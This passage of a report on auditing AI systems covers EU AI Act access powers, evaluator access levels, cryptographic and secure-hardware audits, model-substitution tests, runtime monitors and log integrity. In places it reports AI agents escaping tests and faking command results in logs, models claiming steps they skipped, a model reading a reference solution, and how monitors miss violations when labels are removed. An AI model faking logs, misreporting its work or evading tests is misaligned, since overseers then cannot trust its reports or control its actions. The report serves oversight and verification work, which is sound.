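5. It issues a certificate or refuses one with reasons. If the training data broke the rules, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

Afterwards, the notified body carries out periodic audits and may visit the places where the provider develops and tests its systems.

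This procedure is mostly an architectural review. It should work well for claims about process, but less well when the documents were written in good faith but are wrong. For example, Anthropic's graders read Mythos Preview's chain of thought by mistake, so a description of the intended training process would have left this out. A good review of quality management might still have helped, because the reviewer could have asked how the company checks what its graders receive and investigated further if the answer was poor.

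### Source code as a last resort

Once a high-risk system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and datasets, limited to what they need for their tasks. They can see the source code only if they give reasons and meet both of these conditions:

- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
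- Tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Authorities have good reason to ask for data first, since training data helped Egler and colleagues' auditing agent much more than conversations with the model did. Many questions about a hiring tool concern its outputs, and authorities can answer these without reading code. The rule also protects trade secrets and stops authorities from demanding code out of habit.

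Its weakness is that a well-hidden fault makes the other checks look sufficient. A regulator who tested a Volkswagen in the laboratory and read the company's documents would have found nothing wrong and had little reason to ask for the engine software. The word "exhausted" may help, because it seems to allow an authority to ask for the code after its other checks have found nothing, as long as it can explain why those checks could not settle the question.

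The code might also not show how the model was trained. Article 74 refers to the source code "of the high-risk AI system", and a provider could argue that this means the software it sells, not the reward function it used in training. An authority investigating the airline's agent might then receive only the scaffold and not learn that the model was trained on customers' ratings.

Nobody has had to settle these questions yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and most other stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

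### The Commission's power to evaluate models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules have applied to the models' providers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

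The Commission normally starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91. Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 92, unlike Article 74, it does not have to exhaust other tests before requesting the code.

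Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, in force since August 2026, the Commission may ask for access to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and anything available to the provider's own employees. It may also inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, which would presumably allow experiments like the one in which researchers edited o3's reasoning about being tested. Where confidentiality requires it, the Commission can make the provider switch off any logging of its access, so that the provider can't study the test questions and train the next model on them.

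On paper, the Commission has stronger powers than the embedded evaluators because it doesn't have to negotiate access. It specifies the access it wants in a decision and can fine a company that refuses. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act.

Finding suitable experts may be harder. The Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible test of independence, but the organisations with the most experience of examining frontier models often got it through agreements with the companies. The Commission may lose their expertise if it applies the test strictly, but a looser approach will leave it with much the same evaluators as the companies, though with better access.

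### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). One set of questions covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

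On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had broken out of tests. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The questions also cover reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)).

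Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. It has therefore not yet publicly used Article 92, and what it knows about these incidents comes mainly from the companies and the press. Even an accurate incident report can leave out incidents that the company never noticed, and somebody would have to search the company's logs to find them.

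Uuk describes an open letter that makes a similar complaint. Its signatories say the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, test results and the use of computing power. The AI Office has limited staff for this. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect.

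### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a provider is exempt if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it could not find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

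An auditor can check fairly easily whether an external evaluation took place, but it is harder to check whether the evaluators had "appropriate" access, time and information. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It allows "appropriate" access to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to three levels of access. Each level includes everything in the one before.

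| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and raw chains of thought; checkpoints; a version without safety training; the option to switch off filters | Instructions and permissions; topics in the training data; safeguards and how well they work | Best practice |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; control over how the model picks words | Detailed methods behind the company's own tests; settings for tools | State of the art |
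| AL3 | Activations and gradients; retraining towards any goal the evaluator chooses | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports; the scaffold's design | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for small updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. They accept that deeper access carries risks. For example, an evaluator can use word probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture. But they think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces and contracts, and that AL2 is clearly feasible. In practice, however, outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, roughly a quarter of the time the Code suggests.

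The mapping is reasonable, but the Code can be read more strictly. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If AL2 is the state of the art, it should be the usual minimum for a powerful new model. The Future of Life Institute's summary also lists activations and gradients among the Code's examples of adequate access, but Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to those for AL3. A company could give its evaluators AL1 access and claim to have complied, and an auditor could not refute the claim without first choosing a reading.

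The standards also depend partly on what companies already do. If every developer offers outsiders only a week of conversations with the model, that becomes the accepted practice. But METR's access to checkpoints and saved episodes from one of OpenAI's training runs may raise what is expected of other developers.

AL3 covers training data, filters and internal test reports but does not mention reward functions, graders or training logs. This gap matters for compliance because an evaluator with every item on the list could still miss that a grader had been reading the model's reasoning. The omission is understandable in a scheme for testing dangerous capabilities, which is concerned with what the model can do. An auditor who wants to know what the model's training rewarded would need to request the missing items too.

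The AI Office is still working out its own position. In October 2026 it published a report on plans to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence from providers (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). It will hold a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts what access embedded evaluators should have, how long they should stay and on what grounds a company may redact their findings. OpenAI and its assessors have so far settled these questions by private agreement.

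### Conceptual soundness in banking

US bank regulators have gone further than most in asking whether a model's design makes sense. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which covers the models that banks use to approve loans, price assets and estimate losses. It asks banks to validate a model in three ways:

- evaluating its conceptual soundness, including its assumptions, data and the evidence behind its design
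- monitoring it in use, to check that it works as intended and that conditions have not changed
- comparing its predictions with what actually happened

Suppose a bank trains a model on loans from 2012 to 2018, tests it on loans from 2019, and finds its predictions accurate. Unemployment fell throughout those years, so the data include no recession, and nobody knows what the model will predict in one. Someone reviewing the model's conceptual soundness would notice this from the dates alone. Training in CoinRun had the same kind of flaw, because the coin never moved.

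SR 11-7 also calls for "effective challenge", critical review by people who are informed, independent of the model's developers and influential enough to get the model changed. The last condition is easy to overlook, as when OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some expert testers' doubts.

Conceptual soundness is harder to judge in a large language model than in a credit model. A reviewer can ask an economist whether income should affect the risk of default, but nobody can check whether each of billions of weights is reasonable. The reviewer can still examine the choices people made, such as the reward function, the training data and the permissions in the scaffold.

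In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, SR 26-2. It keeps conceptual soundness as part of validation but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank's traditional credit model but not an agent that talks to the bank's customers, though the bank could sensibly apply the same questions to the agent.

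### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments or negative. Tlaie and Farrell cite these audits as a precedent for AI because the auditors can access source code and all relevant data. Unlike an authority under Article 74 of the AI Act, a platform's auditor does not have to try other checks before getting access to source code.

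Some of the duties are easy to audit, such as the duty to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Others are vague. For example, platforms must assess the systemic risks that arise from their services, including from their design, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. An auditor has to decide what counts as effective before checking whether a platform has achieved it, and the regulator may disagree.

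In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system, which it said could lead to compulsive use. It found that TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk and had disregarded signs of it, such as how much time children spent on the app at night. It also thought the app's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service, for example by phasing out infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks. TikTok rejected the findings.

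The alleged fault is in how TikTok presents videos, so an audit of the videos it recommends could find every one harmless and miss the problem. Because no article of the Digital Services Act bans infinite scroll, the case depends on several claims that require different kinds of evidence.

Anyone can confirm that TikTok has infinite scroll by opening the app. To find out whether the company considered children's use at night, an auditor can read its risk assessments and the data its staff had at the time. It is much harder to establish whether infinite scroll causes compulsive use. Heavy users may scroll a lot because they like the app, so comparing them with light users would not show whether the feature is the cause. TikTok could test this by turning infinite scroll off for a random sample of users and comparing how often they and other users open the app after midnight. An auditor should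 ask whether TikTok has run such an experiment and, if so, see the results.

Even if an experiment clearly showed that removing infinite scroll cut night-time use by 10%, somebody would still have to decide whether a platform that kept the feature had taken "effective" measures, because no experiment can answer that question.

### Turning duties into claims

The same difficulty arises with human oversight. Many rules and policies call for "adequate" or "effective" oversight. Suppose the airline requires an employee to approve every refund above $100. An auditor can confirm from the scaffold's code that the agent can't pay these refunds without approval. But if the employee gets 400 requests an hour and approves them all, few people would call the oversight adequate, and the auditor has no agreed threshold for failing it.

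A usable standard might require reviewers to catch at least 95% of wrong refunds at their normal workload. An auditor could then mix 60 wrong requests into an ordinary week's work. If the reviewers caught all 60, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate would be about 3/60, or 5%, which would just meet the standard. Lawmakers, regulators or standards bodies should decide whether 95% is the right figure; otherwise the auditor or the company will decide.

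The table lists typical duties with the methods that could verify them. Where the last column is "Yes", auditors cannot use any method to decide whether the duty has been met until somebody sets a standard.

| Duty | Source | How to verify it | Does it need a standard first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a hiring tool's impact ratios | Local Law 144 | Recalculate them from selection records | No. The city's rules give the formula |
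| Disclose that a hiring tool is in use | Local Law 144 | Inspect the employer's software and watch how recruiters use it | Partly. Employers can dispute what "substantially" means |
| Follow approved quality procedures | AI Act, Annex VII | Architectural review: records, interviews and site visits | No |
| Train on "sufficiently representative" data | AI Act | Architectural review: inspect the datasets | Yes. Representative of whom, and how closely? |
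| Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy | AI Act | Behavioural tests | Yes. What error rate, on what mix of cases? |
| Resist attempts to manipulate the system | AI Act | Adversarial audit | Yes. How skilled an attacker, with what access? |
| Provide "adequate" or "effective" human oversight | AI Act; many company policies | Review permissions, then test reviewers with planted errors | Yes. What share of errors must they catch, and how fast? |
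| Report serious incidents | AI Act | Adversarial audit: search the logs and compare them with the reports | Partly. Borderline cases need a clear definition |
| Give external evaluators 20 business days | Code of Practice | Check access records and ask the evaluators | No, unless the provider argues that less time is enough |
| Give external evaluators "appropriate" access | Code of Practice | Compare what they requested with what they received | Yes. Which level, for which models? |
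| Use a conceptually sound model | US bank guidance | Architectural review by independent experts | Partly. Experts can find clear flaws but may disagree about the rest |
| Take "effective" measures against compulsive use | Digital Services Act | Controlled experiments and usage records | Yes. How large a reduction is enough? |

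## Checking that the audited system is the one in use

An audit finding that the airline's agent meets every standard can be out of date a week later. The airline might switch to a newer model, reword the agent's instructions or connect another tool. If the agent has long-term memory, it can also change without any action by the airline. For example, it might save a customer's remark that gold-card holders have no refund limit.

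A single new permission can invalidate a conclusion about the design. Suppose a reviewer concludes in March, from the $100 limit in the airline's payment function, that the agent can't give anyone more than that at a time. In April, the airline lets the agent issue travel vouchers to help stranded passengers faster. The vouchers go through a separate system with no limit, and passengers can exchange them for cash. The proof about the payment function is still correct, because that function hasn't changed. But the reviewer's conclusion no longer holds, because it also depended on the agent having no other way to give away money.

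The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". To detect such a modification, auditors need some way to check whether the system in use in April is the same one they examined in March.

### Commit, run and verify

Publishing the code doesn't provide this link, because the airline could publish one set of refund rules and run another. Even the same code can behave differently with another version of a software library. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposed using cryptography to let an organisation show that it fixed a rule in advance and applied it in every case, without having to reveal the rule.

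Suppose the airline uses a secret formula to decide claims for compensation. The method has three steps:

1. Commit. The airline adds a long random number to the formula's code and puts both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string called a hash. It publishes the hash before deciding any claims. Nobody can work out the formula from the hash, and the airline can't feasibly find a second formula with the same hash.
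2. Run. For each claim, the airline runs the formula and also computes a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that the formula behind the published hash gives this decision for this passenger's details, without revealing the formula.
3. Verify. The passenger checks the proof against the hash. If the airline used a different formula, the check fails.

A court can later order the airline to hand over the code and the random number, then recompute the hash to confirm that they are the originals.

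In many zero-knowledge systems, the prover breaks the calculation into simple arithmetic steps and encodes the record of these steps so that one wrong step would cause errors in much of the encoded record. The verifier checks a few randomly chosen places, so a false record will almost certainly fail. Random numbers mixed into the record stop the checked places from revealing anything.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the airline would have to commit to its random numbers too. Otherwise, it could run the model several times, keep the answer it liked best and still produce a valid proof.

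This method requires very little trust beyond standard cryptographic assumptions and correct proof software. But it shows only that the airline applied the committed formula to the details it entered, not that the formula is fair or the details are correct.

A developer could prove the results of an evaluation in the same way. It would commit to a model's weights, prove the model's score on a set of test questions, and later prove that the same weights produced each customer's answer. The main obstacle is computing time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. A language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, so at that rate a 3,000-token answer would take 85 days to prove. Proof systems have become faster since then, but Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025),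 in *Attestable Audits*, still describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own, which uses secure hardware.

### Audits in secure hardware

Schnabl and colleagues run the audit in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer with encrypted memory. It is designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The hardware signs a hash of the loaded software with a secret key that nobody can extract. The audit works like this:

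1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring code.
2. The auditor sends these into the environment in encrypted form, and the developer sends in the model. Neither can see the other's files.
3. The environment runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed statement that links it to hashes of the model and the test.
4. When customers use the product, another secure environment loads the model only if its hash matches. Each answer comes with a signed receipt.

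The developer therefore can't study the test questions in advance or replace the model afterwards without losing the receipts. Schnabl and colleagues tried the audit on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, using Amazon's secure environment. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
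| Secure environment | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor with the same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The secure environment cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it could use only ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect that the overhead could fall to about five times with GPUs that have similar protection built in.

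The researchers compressed the model to fit it into the secure environment, storing its weights less precisely, which partly explains its lower accuracy score. Their method lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the full one. That record doesn't show that the two behave alike, so an auditor would have to test how much they differ.

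Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, which in this case is the cloud provider. Researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. A developer could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and let users choose which signature to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model.

The hash for the airline's agent would have to cover its instructions, tools and permissions as well as the model. If it covered only the model, the agent with the voucher tool would still produce valid receipts. Long-term memory is harder to include. Schnabl and colleagues start every session with a blank memory, which wouldn't work for an agent that is supposed to remember its customers.

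### Testing which model is answering

Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware both need the operator's cooperation. Without it, an auditor can still compare the system's answers with those of the model it is supposed to be. Many companies rent models through another firm's interface, and that firm can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model.

Gao and colleagues developed a statistical test for this. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the genuine model and from the service, lines up pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they match. Let a be the average number of matches between two answers from the genuine model, b the average between two answers from the service, and c the average between one answer from each. The distance between the two sources is then

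a + b − 2c

If the service runs the genuine model with the same settings, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If a is 30, b is 34 and c is 25, the distance is 14. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sources and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 14 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

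With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or otherwise altered models at a median rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

The airline's auditor could save a set of answers in March and compare them with new ones in April, without knowing which model the airline uses. A difference would show that something had changed, but the cause could be the model, the instructions or a setting.

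Small changes are harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the same test's detection rate for compression of smaller models was usually only about 5%, no better than its false alarm rate. Classifiers trained to recognise a compressed model's text did no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because a seller can instruct it to give another name.

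A seller can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test. Or it can substitute the cheaper model only occasionally. If 1% of requests go to the cheaper model, a sample of 250 answers will contain two or three from it on average, too few to change the distance much. Newer methods, including those in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), are therefore designed to estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute.

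Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5. They identified 17 of these services, which 187 academic papers had used, and tested eight models from each of three services. A fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, matched 11 of the 24 to a model other than the one advertised. In a separate check with known models, the tool missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, while Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67%.

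A single benchmark score may not reveal that a seller has substituted one model for another. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 42.9%, so a buyer who checked only that score would not have noticed the substitution. The gap is wider on competition mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3%.

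Confirming the model's identity isn't enough either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they averaged about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A hospital that relied on Google's result but used one of these resellers would have been using a much worse system than the one tested.

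An auditor therefore needs to decide which changes matter. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports a test meant to detect a different model and ignore harmless adjustments. The test flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slight change in the randomness of the same model's answers 8% of the time, but it flagged a switch between minimum and high reasoning effort 61% of the time. A buyer worried about fraud might call that a false alarm, but a compliance auditor would probably want to know about the switch, because a model that reasons less may follow rules less reliably.

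All these tests assume that the reference answers are genuine. A pass also covers only the period of the test, since a reseller could change models the next day.

### Checking each action as it happens

Some rules can be enforced whichever model is running. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. It records messages and tool calls, and blocks those that break any of four data protection rules. One rule requires consent before the agent uses personal data for marketing. If a customer writes that they agreed to marketing yesterday, the agent may treat this as consent and try to email them an advertisement. The monitor checks for a consent record, which only the company's consent system can create, and blocks the email if there is none.

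Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents, including one for an airline, with prompts designed to provoke violations. Without the monitor, the airline's agent broke the consent rule in 38% of conversations with one set of prompts and 98% with another. With the monitor, no violations got through for any agent.

That perfect result was almost guaranteed because the monitor had exact labels for the personal data in each message. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the labels, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the rule. With half the labels removed, up to 60% got through. Adding wrong labels at a rate of 10% made the monitor flag up to 16% of harmless conversations. An auditor should therefore test the labelling at least as carefully as the rules.

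The monitor also keeps a record that outsiders can check. Kahani and colleagues wrote a second version of the rules for auditors to run on stored records, and it gave the same verdicts as the monitor on all 720 test conversations.

### Comparing what an agent said with what it did

Without records like these, an auditor may have to rely on the agent's own account of its work. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared such accounts with logs of the models' tool use. In one experiment, six models had to check 50 files, and none read them individually. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten of its sessions to read the files one at a time, but processed them in a batch each time.

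These are older models, and Shin describes the prompt behind this result only as "check these files", so it is unclear how firmly the prompt required the models to read the files separately. With an explicit ban on batch reading, compliance ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini. Another task is more worrying because it offered no batch tool as a shortcut. The models were supposed to find and mask personal data before analysing it, but they followed that order in only 4% of sessions.

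Nine people then read the text from 29 sessions without seeing the logs. Their majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Shin offers a proof that no reader, human or machine, can reliably detect the gap from text alone. But the proof assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the model's behaviour is statistically independent of the text, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. A model's text also sometimes reveals a shortcut, as when Claude Opus 5 told a user that it had read the reference solution. If the airline's agent says it checked a passenger's identity, the auditor should still look for that check in the log.

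### What a log can miss

A reliable log entry shows that the agent did something, but the log may omit other actions, either because the agent used a tool that doesn't write to it or because somebody deleted the entries. Entries can also be false. In the Hugging Face incident, agents replaced the real results of some commands with fake ones.

Hashes can protect entries once they are in the log. If each entry includes a hash of the one before it, and the airline publishes the latest hash every day, changing or deleting an earlier entry will leave a mismatch. But this can't reveal an action that was never logged.

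To find unlogged actions, an auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't control. If the airline's bank lists 1,204 refunds by the agent and the agent's log lists 1,198, six are missing from the log. This works well for payments because the bank keeps its own accounts. But if the agent looks up a passenger's medical needs for no good reason, there may be no second record unless the database logs who reads it.

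It is safer to design the system so that the agent can't act without leaving a record. If only the monitor holds the passwords to the airline's tools, every tool call has to pass through it. A reviewer can confirm this from the permissions, but has to check again whenever they change. If the airline gave the agent its own password for the voucher system, the agent could issue a $900 voucher that appeared in neither the monitor's record nor the bank's list of refunds.
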